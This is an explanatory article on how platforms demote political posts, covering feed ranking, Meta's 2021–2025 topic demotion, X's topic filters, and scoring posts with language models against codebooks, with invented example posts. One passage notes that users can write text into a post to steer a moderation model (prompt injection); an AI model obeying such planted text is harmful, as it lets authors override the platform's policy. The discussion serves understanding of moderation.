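# Using Language Models to Score Political Posts and Reduce Their Reach

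## What reach reduction is and where a language model enters

Reach reduction, or demotion, is a form of content moderation in which a social media platform leaves a post online but shows it to fewer people or places it lower in their feeds. The post usually stays on the author's profile, where anyone can find it. A demotion that the platform hides from the author is called a shadow ban, although many people use that term for any demotion.

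Large platforms began to acknowledge reach reduction in 2018. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) traces the practice from Facebook and Instagram, which announced a policy in May 2018, to YouTube in January 2019 and then to Twitter, LinkedIn, TikTok and Reddit. The early targets included clickbait, false medical claims and conspiracy theories. Politics followed after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, announced tests of a feed with less political content.

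To demote a kind of post, a platform first has to find it among hundreds of millions of others. Companies have mostly used classifiers, programs that engineers train to sort posts into categories using large collections of posts that people have already rated. With a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, staff can instead write a description of the posts they want to demote. The model compares each new post with the description and sends a score to the feed software.

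### How a feed is built

A feed is the stream of posts that a user sees on opening the app. A recommender system picks the posts, and its design varies little between companies. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the usual sequence of steps from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. A platform can demote a post at any step.

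The sequence starts with a filter. Automated systems remove posts that the law or the platform's rules forbid, and flag others for special treatment later. This step normally runs once per post, with the same result for every user. A platform can demote a post by leaving it on the site but removing it from the pool that feeds draw on.

The system then collects candidate posts for one user. Thorburn and colleagues put the usual number at around 500. Twitter said in 2023 that its feed selected about 1,500 from hundreds of millions of recent posts, with half on average coming from accounts the user followed. A post that isn't selected will not appear however far the user scrolls. Platforms often exclude posts only for users who don't follow the account. For example, YouTube said in 2019 that videos it had stopped recommending widely could still appear in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

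Scoring comes next. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Most platforms also add terms that have nothing to do with the user's tastes, such as the probability that a post is low-quality news. In simplified form:

score = a × P(like) + b × P(comment) + c × P(share) − d × P(post fits the demoted category)

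The last term is the demotion. A post that suits the user very well can still rank near the top if d is small, but it will rank low if d is large.

Last, the system sorts the candidates by score and adjusts the order. Instagram, for instance, has penalised successive posts by the same author in its Explore view to keep the selection varied. A platform can also push a post down at this point, or drop it in a final check before display. It can apply any of these measures only to certain users, based on their age, region or personal settings. When Instagram gave users a control for "sensitive" recommendations in July 2021, the default was "limit".

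The size of a penalty is a poor guide to its effect, because people who never see a post cannot reshare it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* illustrates this with a simulated network in which the platform lowers the chance that users see a post in their feeds. Lowering that chance by 10 percent hardly changed the post's reach, but lowering it by 20 percent cut its reach tenfold and kept it within the author's immediate circle. These figures come from a toy model, but they are a reason not to assume that a small penalty has a mild effect.

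### One post, four treatments

Suppose Marta, who has 400 followers, writes after an election: "If you voted for them, you are not my neighbour. You are what is wrong with this country." The post is hostile to the other party's voters, but it contains no threat, slur or checkable factual claim. A platform that wanted to act on it would have four main options.

| Treatment | What her followers see | What strangers see | What Marta can notice |
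|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | A gap, or a notice | A gap, or a notice | The post has gone |
| Warning label | The post with a notice on or over it | The same | The notice |
| Exclusion from recommendations | The post in its usual place | Nothing, unless they visit her profile or follow a link | Fewer views from people who do not follow her |
| Down-ranking | The post, further down the feed | The post, less often and further down | Fewer views, with no visible cause |

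Down-ranking can keep Marta's posts from even her own followers, since most people never reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30 percent of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

In practice the categories overlap. X's *Our range of enforcement options* groups measures of quite different severity under limited visibility. The milder ones move a post down among the replies to another post, or keep it out of search results, trends and recommended notifications. The more severe ones remove the post from both the recommended feed and the feed of followed accounts, or confine it to the author's profile, so few people will see it unless they look for it. X also labels posts whose visibility it has limited, which combines the second treatment with the third or fourth.

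### Why platforms prefer demotion, and what critics object to

Twitter published the best-known statement of the idea, "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach", in April 2023, six months after Elon Musk bought the company and shortly before he renamed it X. Twitter presented restricted visibility as an alternative to either leaving a post up or taking it down. It said users could express their opinions without fear of censorship, but it would make posts that broke its rules harder to find. It promised to label those posts publicly with the rule in question and to place no advertisements beside them. At first, the labels applied only to posts that might break the rule against hateful conduct. Users whose posts were labeled could send feedback, but Twitter did not guarantee a reply or restored reach. It was still working on a way to appeal.

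The slogan goes back to 2018, when the researcher Renée DiResta argued that free speech does not entail free reach. Platforms took up the argument because it let them act on harmful posts without deleting them. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, wherever the company draws the line. On this account, stricter rules would only move the problem, whereas reducing the reach of posts near the line would remove the reward for writing them. Gillespie doubts this account of human taste and notes that the curves Zuckerberg published with it look mathematical but are not.

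Gillespie also spoke informally with a dozen or more employees at five platforms, who gave more pragmatic reasons for demoting posts. They said demotion draws less political criticism than removal, especially from conservatives who accuse platforms of censorship, and suits material that staff find hard to define or that changes quickly. Gillespie adds that a platform can keep earning advertising money from people who seek out a demoted post.

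Whether demotion is the gentler remedy depends on what would have happened to the post otherwise. Twitter's 2023 policy covered posts that appeared to break its rules, so Twitter might well have removed those posts under a stricter policy. Facebook and YouTube demote posts that come close to breaking a rule without breaking it. Marta's post is within the rules, so demoting it restricts speech that the platform would otherwise have left alone.

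Critics mainly complain that authors cannot tell when a platform has reduced a post's reach. *An end to shadow banning?*, a legal analysis (Leerssen, 2023), contrasts this with hidden removal, which a user can quickly check by logging out or asking a friend to look for the post. A demoted post is still there when the friend looks, and its author sees only low view counts, which are normal. According to research that the Knight First Amendment Institute cites, the most viewed video on a TikTok account has on average 64 times as many views as the account's median video. With swings that large, a penalty is very hard to spot from one author's view counts. The same uncertainty leads people to suspect demotions that never happened.

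Leerssen considers demotion arguably more restrictive than removal because an author who does not know of a decision cannot contest it. Platforms give the least visible treatment to borderline cases, where they are most likely to be wrong. YouTube's handling of advertising revenue suggests what disclosure may change. Until 2018, creators could not tell which of their videos YouTube had cut off from advertising. Once it began to show each video's status, creators found what they saw as inconsistency and discrimination, and some protested publicly or moved to other platforms.

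A deeper version of the objection is that "demotion" has no clear meaning, because a ranked feed has no normal level of reach to measure against. Leerssen answers that one part of the platform's system scores a post by expected engagement, and another part may then lower that score because of what the post contains. This second step is a demotion, and the platform knows when it has carried one out, even if nobody can calculate how many views the post lost. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, expressly counts demotion as content moderation. Gillespie does not call for an end to the practice. He accepts that it may be the most mature step platforms have taken, and wants the public to scrutinise it as closely as removal.

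### Predicting engagement and judging content

Leerssen's distinction also separates two kinds of model. An engagement model learns from past clicks, likes and viewing time to estimate what a given user will do with a post, so its estimates differ between users. A content model estimates whether a post meets a definition, such as hostility toward the other party's supporters. This estimate depends only on the post, so a platform can compute it once and reuse it for every viewer. Both kinds may use the same technology. In the code that X (2026) published, a model adapted from the language model Grok predicts likes, replies and blocks, while separate classifiers check posts for spam and rule violations.

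An engagement model can also reduce the reach of political posts. Facebook at first counted an "Angry" reaction as stronger engagement than a "Like". After finding that angry reactions were associated with low-quality posts and disinformation, it cut their weight to zero. Posts that drew many angry reactions then lost reach, though no model had judged their content. Such changes affect whole styles of posting at once. Demotion by a content model is more selective because a platform can define the particular kind of political speech it wants to demote. Platforms use language models to score political posts for this second kind of demotion.

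### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and written instructions

The oldest way to judge content is to match words. Tumblr, for example, used to return no results when a user searched for the tag "#porn". A word list is predictable and takes little computing power. But it misses posts like Marta's, which contains no word that a sensible list would include, and it wrongly flags posts that quote an insult in order to condemn it.

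A trained classifier learns from a large number of posts that human raters have marked. It finds which features go with which rating and uses them to rate new posts. Facebook appears to reuse the classifiers that find posts for removal, deleting posts with very high scores and demoting those that score just below that level. YouTube trained a separate classifier for demotion, using raters who had extra time and were encouraged to look things up. Such systems can make mistakes no person would, as when Facebook's software flagged a picture of onions as overtly sexual. They are also slow to change, since a new definition generally requires new ratings and new training.

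A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training, it can follow instructions written in ordinary language, so it can classify text without a new set of labelled examples for each category.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic method. The model receives an instruction, the platform's policy and the post as one text, and estimates the probability that the post violates the policy. The input can also include facts about the author, such as a biography, a follower count and recent posts. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of several moderation models, describes one way to compute the score. Google's ShieldGemma receives a policy and a post, and its score is based on the probability that it answers "Yes" compared with "No". A score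 above 0.5 counts as a violation. For Marta's post, the policy might be a two-sentence definition of hostility toward another party's voters, and the score might be 0.8.

The main attraction of language models is that platforms can revise their policies quickly. OpenAI, which sells such models, claimed in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) that they shorten the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. A platform that decides to exempt satire can add a sentence to its policy and rescore its posts the same day. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, agree that this is appealing but point out that people still have to draft and test the new wording before use, and that this work determines how quickly a policy can change.

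Language models also handle context better. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave current models the written policy of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, and tested them on posts the researchers had labelled by hand. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7 percent broke the rules. Bluesky's own moderation system flagged no posts wrongly but found only 12 percent of the violations. The best model found 67 percent, and 55 percent of its flags were correct. Only 31 percent of another leading model's flags were correct. Much of Bluesky's policy concerns sexual and violent images, so these figures don't predict how well models would detect political hostility, which people disagree about more.

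The method's weakness is that its results depend on the wording and the model. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in how a policy is phrased or presented can alter decisions about the same posts. Majumdar and colleagues measured a similar effect by varying how much of Bluesky's policy they gave the models. Detailed rules roughly halved the rate at which models flagged posts, compared with bare category descriptions, yet 95 to 96 percent of each model's decisions stayed the same. Only about three posts in a hundred deserve a flag, so a change in four or five decisions per hundred is small relative to all posts but very large relative to the number of violations.

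Neumann and colleagues add two technical reasons for caution. The company that built the model has placed its own instructions above the platform's, and users can write text into a post to steer the model, which is called prompt injection. They conclude that such systems should assist human decisions, not replace them, and report that few platforms yet rely on these models alone because of cost, bias and poorer results outside English.

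Replacing the model can change the outcome even when the policy stays the same. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models Bluesky's full rules, the models agreed on most posts. One recurring disagreement was over rudeness. Qwen 3.5 often accepted posts that Gemma 4 labelled rude. When asked which rules were behind their answers, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions to it. Marta's post is the kind they disagreed on, so a platform could change her reach by switching models.

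## Deciding which political posts to demote

Before a language model can score political posts, the platform has to decide what the score should measure. It has three main options. It can demote every post about politics, whatever its tone. It can demote only posts that discuss politics in a certain way, such as with contempt for the other party's voters or approval of political violence. Or it can identify posts about politics and let each user choose to see fewer of them.

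Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, began demoting political posts based on their topic in 2021 and largely stopped in 2025. Its experience is the main evidence of how this approach works at scale.

### Meta's demotion by topic, 2021 to 2025

Three weeks after the Capitol attack, Zuckerberg announced a less political feed and said Facebook would stop recommending political groups, as Axios' *Big Tech bolts politics* (2021) reported. He said users did not want "politics and fighting" to take over the service.

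Stepanov and Gupta, two Meta product directors, kept a public log of the tests that followed, *Political Content in Feeds*. In February 2021 they wrote that Facebook would reduce political content for a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. Posts from official government agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities were exempt. In August Facebook began ranking political posts with less weight on the chance that a user would comment or share, and more on the chance that the user would give negative feedback. It applied the lower weight on comments and shares worldwide in July 2022.

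The log does not include the most drastic step, which The Wall Street Journal described in January 2023 from internal documents. In late 2021, Zuckerberg and Meta's board, tired of accusations of bias and censorship, chose the strongest of several options and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation rose. Election Law Blog reprinted the opening of the Journal article.

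Pixel Envy's *Meta Says Threads Users Will Not Be Recommended ‘Political’ Posts* quotes a Journal report that just testing a broad demotion of civic content on a fraction of users also cut charitable donations through Facebook's fundraising tool by 10 percent. Humanitarian groups, parent-teacher associations and hospital fundraisers stood to lose much of their engagement. The wording doesn't make clear whether donations fell by 10 percent among the test users or across the whole site. The category's breadth is the likely cause, since appeals for money often concern poverty, illness or schools.

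An internal presentation explained that the plan misfired because most users wanted as much civic content as they were getting, or more, but disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it. The demotion did not improve Facebook's reputation either. About 60 percent of American users thought Facebook was bad for politics, and that share did not change, according to Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, which also quotes the Journal.

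Meta retreated from heavy demotion after an internal analysis found that it came at a "high and inefficient cost", The Washington Times (2023) reported. It settled on the method it announced in July 2022. The public log described "less emphasis" on comments and shares, but an internal document shows that Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to score political posts entirely. In the simplified formula for a feed score, it set b and c to zero and left d unchanged. Politics made up less than 3 percent of views in the feed by the time of the Journal's article, down from 6 percent around the 2020 election, according to Social Media Today. A Meta spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had tested various approaches and chosen changes that reduced politics while giving people the experiences they wanted.

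Nothing Meta has disclosed suggests that a large language model selected these posts. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Pan, Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's best-documented tool, the civic classifier, which predicts whether a post concerns politics, such as elections and activism, or social issues that affect many people, such as the economy, racism, education and the environment. In Meta's checks on English-language Facebook posts, 83 percent of the posts the classifier flagged were civic, and it found 82 percent of all the civic posts. On Spanish-language Instagram posts, the figures were 80 and 60 percent. The log does not include the name of the classifier used in the feed tests, but according to the log, by 2023 Meta was also using the comments under a post to judge whether it was political.

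In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, outside researchers Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) counted reactions, as a stand-in for views, to 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions fell by about 78 percent between 2021 and 2024. Over the same years they rose for 21 pages belonging to shops, sports leagues and other non-news organisations. The news outlets kept posting at a steady rate or more often, so a change in ranking is the most likely explanation. Low-quality outlets lost the most, which seems to contradict the Journal, but both accounts may be correct because the Journal described views during one phase of the policy, while Talaga and colleagues followed reactions over several years.

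Elected politicians lost reach as well. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, followed 901 Italian accounts. Members of parliament elected in both 2018 and 2022 averaged about 53,000 views per post before the policy and 15,000 at the lowest point. Anti-establishment pages, which Giglietto labels extremist, lost only 24 percent of their views per post. They also posted about 60 percent more often, so their total weekly views rose by 14 percent. This pattern fits poorly with the policy's aim of calming the feed, but Giglietto had no non-political pages for comparison, and interest in politics may have dropped after Italy's 2022 election.

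In February 2024 Meta extended the approach to Instagram and Threads, which would stop recommending political content from accounts a user did not follow. Followers would see an account's posts as before. Axios' *First look* (2024) reported that people who posted too much about politics would become ineligible for recommendation, but could regain eligibility by editing or deleting recent posts, asking for a review or avoiding politics for a while. The limit was on by default, and many users noticed it only when others posted instructions for turning it off.

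Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, estimated in *Meta’s Political Content Limit Causes Steep Drop in Reach for Accounts* (2024) that five large Instagram accounts, including Hillary Clinton's, lost 65 percent of their reach per post in ten weeks. The estimate is weak evidence because the group fitted a straight line to eleven weeks of data, multiplied the weekly decline by ten and had no comparison accounts. All five accounts were also progressive, because the conservative ones the group approached did not agree to take part, according to its *Facebook suppresses political content* (2024).

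Meta announced the reversal on 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that many users had asked for political content and that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around it (The Washington Times, 2025). After the reversal, average reactions to news posts nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193, but Talaga and colleagues found that only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. Views of posts by the Italian members of parliament recovered to 65 percent of their earlier level.

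The current policy, Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, dates from September 2025. Meta now treats political posts more like other posts, may recommend them from accounts a user does not follow, and lets users adjust how many they see. Users' settings now depend on the category that Mosseri called impractical, which Meta still defines as posts "potentially related to things like laws, elections or social topics".

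### What counts as political

Meta never defined political content precisely. The Markup's *Instagram Creators* (2024) found three wordings in use at once. The announcement mentioned laws, elections and social topics. A help page added governments, and the settings screen widened social topics to those that "affect a group of people and/or society at large". A Meta spokeswoman later told The Washington Post that social topics could include any problem, such as crime, that affects people and results from what others do or fail to do. Techdirt asked in *Meta’s Plans To Downplay Political Content Is, Itself, A Political Decision* whether a discussion of hospital billing would qualify, and Pixel Envy asked the same about a comparison of gas and electric stoves.

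Researchers define "political" differently in their instructions to language models. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) instructs its model to label a tweet political only if it clearly refers to such things as public policy, political institutions, parties or candidates, and to label unclear cases not political. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) also counts "politically relevant social issues". *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, uses a definition between these two. It counts a post about public power or societal conflict as political if that is the post's main content, but not if the post is primarily personal or commercial.

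Other researchers write rules for particular subjects. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) classifies gossip about a royal family as political only if it criticises the monarchy or praises it significantly. A platform could include a list of such rules in a language model's instructions.

Six invented posts illustrate how much the choice of rule affects which posts are demoted. No company has published scores for posts like these, so each entry is a judgment about how a rule's wording applies to a post.

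| Post | Narrow topic rule | Meta's 2024 wording | Manner rule (hostility to the other party's voters) | User who has asked for less politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gas stoves can make asthma worse. We switched to induction." | Keep | Probably demote | Keep | Probably wants to see it |
| "The hospital billed me $3,000 for twenty minutes. How do they get away with it?" | Keep | Demote | Keep | Could go either way |
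| "One family in six here skipped meals last month. Please give to the food bank." | Keep | Demote | Keep | Probably wants to see it |
| "Police have charged a man over Tuesday's shooting at the station." | Keep | Demote | Keep | Probably wants to see it |
| "I'm voting for Ana Ruiz because she will save the night buses." | Demote | Demote | Keep | Wants it hidden |
| Marta's post about people who "voted for them" | Probably demote | Demote | Demote | Wants it hidden |

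Meta's wording treats the food bank's appeal and Marta's insult alike, which is consistent with the fall in donations. The narrow rule avoids that mistake, but oddly it demotes proposals for fixing a problem while leaving complaints about it alone. If the stove owner added "the city should stop allowing them in new homes", the post would refer to public policy and lose reach. The patient's post would also lose reach if it asked for a change in the law.

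A platform that demoted only explicitly political pages, instead of judging individual posts, would miss most political posts. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected posts from about 17,000 pages and groups that American Facebook users followed. They used GPT-5 to categorize the pages by name and a smaller language model, Llama 3.3, to label 187 million posts. Explicitly political pages supplied only 16 percent of the political posts, while news pages supplied 44 percent and pages about other subjects 31 percent.

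Zaman and colleagues also estimate that 18 percent of what the followed pages and groups posted was political, six times Meta's figure of 3 percent. Meta's figure is a share of views across the whole feed, including posts from friends, so the two are not directly comparable. Their definitions of political content may also differ. A platform's promise to halve political content means little unless the platform publishes its definition and its way of counting.

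### Demotion by manner

The strongest argument for demoting posts by manner is Meta's finding that users objected to divisiveness more than to politics. Of the six posts in the table, a rule against hostility would demote only Marta's. Ana Ruiz's supporter and her opponent's supporter could both still campaign. Authors could also keep their reach without dropping the subject, as Marta could by criticising the party's policies without disowning its voters.

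*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports experiments that separated hostile posts from other political posts, using eight categories that cover animosity and antidemocratic attitudes. Users marked hostile posts as favourites less often than other political posts, and did not share them more often. So demoting hostile posts need not mean demoting a platform's most popular political posts.

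Tone is harder to judge than subject, though. Language models disagree about rudeness even when they follow identical rules, and a short post rarely includes its own background. Marta might be writing about neighbours who voted to close her daughter's school, or she might simply despise the other party, and the same words would get the same score. A reader who knew about the school might think her anger was justified. A rule against hostility most affects people with a grievance. It also lets through a courteous argument for taking away a minority's right to vote, unless the definition covers antidemocratic views, in which case the platform is judging opinions as well as tone.

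Support for political violence is the easier case when a post directly calls for an attack on an official. The instructions need exceptions for posts that defend an armed uprising from two centuries ago or quote a threat in order to condemn it.

If a rule demotes posts for their tone but applies only to politics, publishers can keep the tone and change the subject. The Wall Street Journal reported that when Facebook reduced the reward for inflammatory posts on politics and health, some publishers moved to sensational crime coverage. Also, if one party's supporters write more hostile posts in a given month, they will lose more reach even if the model applies the rule evenly. Whether that counts as bias is a separate question from whether the model makes more mistakes about one side.

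### Leaving the choice to users

In March 2026, X began testing a filter that let people show or hide nine topics, including "Politics" and "Iran Conflict", in the For You feed. This feed mixes in posts from accounts the user does not follow. *X is testing a new feature that lets you customize topics* reports that the test covered iPhone users in the United States, Canada and much of the Middle East.

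In April X added Snooze Topics, which lets users switch off a topic such as "Politics", "Sports" or "AI" in the For You feed for 24 hours. According to *What is X’s [Snooze Topics]?* (2026), the control was available only to paying subscribers, on iPhones and the web, and did not apply to the feed of followed accounts. On the same day X launched custom timelines, which let subscribers pin a feed on one of more than 75 topics to their home tab. MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* reports that Grok, X's language model, powers these timelines. Snooze Topics presumably uses the same sorting of posts by topic.

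Controls that let readers snooze political posts raise fewer objections because the reader makes the decision. Someone who snoozes politics before bed has no reason to complain about the posts that disappear, and nobody else's feed changes. Authors lose only readers who asked for a break, and the 24-hour limit keeps a choice made in a passing mood from becoming permanent. The platform also has less to gain from skewing the definition of "political", since users can switch the filter off when it hides posts they want.

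Grok may also assign posts to the wrong topic. If it filed the food bank's appeal under "Politics", the post would disappear from the For You feed of everyone who had snoozed that topic, including people who would have given money. If it classed a post about a council election as local news, the post could be missing from a politics timeline. According to Social Media Today, the value of X's timelines depends on how accurately Grok selects posts. Readers cannot easily catch these errors because they don't see what the filter removed.

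A single switch also hides posts by Ana Ruiz's supporter along with Marta's, although Meta's research suggests that many people would prefer to hide only Marta's. A platform could instead offer a setting for hostile posts, but it would have to define hostility.

Meta's record shows how much the default matters. Meta also described its 2024 limit on political content as a matter of choice, but it turned the limit on by default, and users had to find the setting to turn it off. A default limit demotes the topic for everyone who doesn't opt out, and authors experience it as a demotion. More than 200 creators signed an open letter asking Meta to make the limit opt-in. Then, on 26 June 2024, the day before a presidential debate, Instagram reset users to the limited setting, and some found that it returned each time they reopened the app. Meta called this an error.

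### Whether any choice is neutral

Techdirt argues that playing down politics is itself political, because someone has to decide which subjects count. People's identities, their food and their choice of books can all become partisan issues. Pixel Envy adds that demoting advocacy favours people who are content with things as they are. The stove example supports this, since the narrow rule demotes the post only once its author asks for a new law. Meta's first test in 2021 also supports it, because the test exempted official government agencies. A ministry's post defending a policy would keep its reach, while a citizen's post attacking the policy might lose it.

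The claim is less convincing as a charge of partisan bias. Tech Policy Press' *Report Finds Meta's Approach to Political Content Reduces Reach for Activist Accounts* notes that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, accused Instagram of suppressing political content in March 2024. Progressive groups were making the same complaint. The Washington Post, quoted in NextDraft's *Meta Morphosis*, found that engagement per Facebook post fell by 60 percent for both the Biden and Trump campaigns between March 2020 and March 2024. A comparison of two campaigns at two dates cannot settle the question, but it gives no sign that the rule favoured one party. It also would not reveal a bias toward incumbents or the status quo.

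The usual defence of demotion is that the feed was never neutral. In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that set off conversations between friends and family. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to the company that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to find readers. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported his complaint, citing internal documents.

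Zaman and colleagues estimate that the 2018 change raised the political share of posts in its first year by 15.5 percent over what they would otherwise have expected. They suggest that the feed filtered out non-political posts. But their data cover what pages published, not what the feed displayed, so the better explanation may be that pages changed what they posted. Even then, a ranking formula with no rule about politics would have changed how much politics was on Facebook.

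This defence shows that leaving a feed alone is also a choice with political results, but it does not justify any particular definition of politics. Meta eventually stopped ranking political posts higher for their predicted comments and shares, which addresses the complaint about engagement more directly than a penalty would. Facebook still had to decide which posts were political. Dropping predicted comments and shares from the ranking of every post would avoid the need for a definition, but Facebook's usage fell even when it dropped them only for sensitive topics.

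Using a language model to decide which posts to demote still requires a political judgment, but the platform has to put that judgment into words. Outsiders cannot read Meta's civic classifier as a rule, whereas a platform could publish the definition it gives a language model, alongside the explanation of its ranking that EU law already requires. Critics could then dispute specific wording, such as a sentence that causes a food bank's posts to be classed as political.

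## Scoring posts with a language model and checking the scores

A platform needs more than a short definition, such as hostility toward the other party's voters, to score posts consistently. Two careful readers could apply that definition to the same hundred posts and pick out different ones. Social scientists address this by writing a codebook, a set of rules detailed enough that trained readers, called coders or annotators, give the same post the same rating.

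Scoring posts with a language model also starts with a codebook, which staff write and turn into instructions for the model. Trained people then label a sample of posts. Staff compare the model's ratings with the people's labels and choose a threshold, the score above which a post counts as part of the category. They need to repeat the comparison whenever the policy or model changes.

The best-documented case is a classifier for partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes. Jia, Lam and colleagues built it for Facebook posts in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues adapted it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024) to re-rank real X feeds and test the effect on readers. They revised that paper in November 2025 and retitled it *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic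 social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

### Writing the codebook

Jia and colleagues took their eight categories from a study that had tested 25 ways of strengthening Americans' democratic attitudes on about 32,000 people. That study measured people's attitudes with survey questions. Because posts don't have attitudes, Jia and colleagues rated how strongly each post would promote the attitude in its audience, so a coder has to guess how readers would respond.

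The last two columns of the table show how closely two people agreed with each other and how closely GPT-4 agreed with people. On this scale, explained below, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Category | Meaning | Two people | GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for party gain | 0.80 | About 0 |
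| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against the other side | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic acts to elect one's own side | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to cooperation between the parties | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side | 0.81 | 0.69 |
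| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other party | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Total score | Sum of the eight ratings | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Two members of the research team rated each post 1 (no sign of the attitude), 2 (some) or 3 (strong) in each of eight categories. For partisan animosity, they looked for two factors: partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither got a 1, a post with one got a 2, and a post with both got a 3. The ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

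The borrowed definitions did not include emotion or exaggeration. The coders added this criterion to the rules for all eight categories while developing them, with odd results. Suppose Ana Ruiz's supporter writes, "I cried with joy when the council saved the night buses!" The post isn't hostile to anyone, but under the written rules it gets a 2 in six categories, including support for partisan violence. Its total is 14 if the other two categories count as 1, compared with about 18 for Marta's post.

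The rules also have gaps. A post gets a 3 for partisan violence if it supports violence and also contains name-calling and exaggeration. It gets a 2 if it contains name-calling or exaggeration but does not support violence. A calm post that supports violence fits neither description, nor that of a 1. Before anyone labels a post, a team can find such gaps by listing every combination of factors and checking that each has exactly one rating. Jia and colleagues expected others to refine their codebook, and their general method does not depend on its details.

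### Turning the codebook into instructions

Jia and colleagues gathered 10,000 political Facebook posts from January 2023 and sampled 405 of them, chosen to cover both popular and little-noticed posts. The two coders rated all 405.

The team then wrote a prompt (the instructions given to the model) for each category. Each prompt contained the category's name and definition, the factors, the rule for converting them into a rating, and a request for the rating followed by a reason. The prompts included no example posts. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 rated each post separately for each category.

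The team used 205 posts to revise the prompt's wording and set aside another 200 for the final test. Rewording a prompt until it matches the human ratings on 205 posts partly fits it to the peculiarities of those posts, so only posts that played no part in the rewording give a fair estimate of how the prompt will do on new ones.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of success is accuracy, the share of posts on which the model and people agree. It misleads when a category is rare. If 2 percent of posts are hostile, a program that flags nothing is right 98 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

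alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each flag 10 percent of posts and disagree on 10 percent of all posts. If each had flagged 10 percent at random, they would have disagreed on 18 percent. Alpha is 1 − 10/18, or about 0.44, although the raters agree on 90 percent of posts. Researchers commonly look for 0.8 or more.

GPT-4's agreement with people on the total score was 0.78, compared with 0.90 between the two people. Piccardi and colleagues write that the classifier is as accurate as trained annotators are consistent with each other, which is somewhat generous. Jia and colleagues also compared how GPT-4 and people ranked the posts, since a feed depends on order. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.75, where 1 means the rankings match exactly.

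GPT-4's total scores were also slightly lower than people's. A uniform shift would keep the posts in the same order but move some of them below a fixed threshold. A platform therefore has to choose its threshold using the model's scores rather than reuse one chosen for human ratings.

GPT-4's accuracy varied widely between categories, which the total does not show. Coders gave 99 percent of the test posts a 1 for support for undemocratic practices, so a program that always answered 1 would have been 99 percent accurate. GPT-4 was 72.5 percent accurate. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of positive cases, which made the prompt hard to calibrate. But positive cases were just as scarce for undemocratic candidates, where GPT-4 was 97.5 percent accurate.

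The wording of the rules may explain the difference. Unlike the rule for candidates, the rule for practices gives a 2 for emotion alone. GPT-4 may have applied the rule for practices literally while the coders used their judgment. The mismatch had little effect on the total, but the classifier would have been useless to a platform that demoted posts for this category alone.

### The version that ran on X

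Piccardi and colleagues needed scores within seconds because their browser extension re-ranked participants' X feeds as they loaded, so they simplified the method. A smaller model first picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, chosen for its speed, then answered yes or no for each of the eight categories, and the number of yeses became the score. They flagged posts that scored four or more as hostile or antidemocratic. Before re-ranking began, flagged posts made up about a third of the political posts that participants saw and a tenth of all posts.

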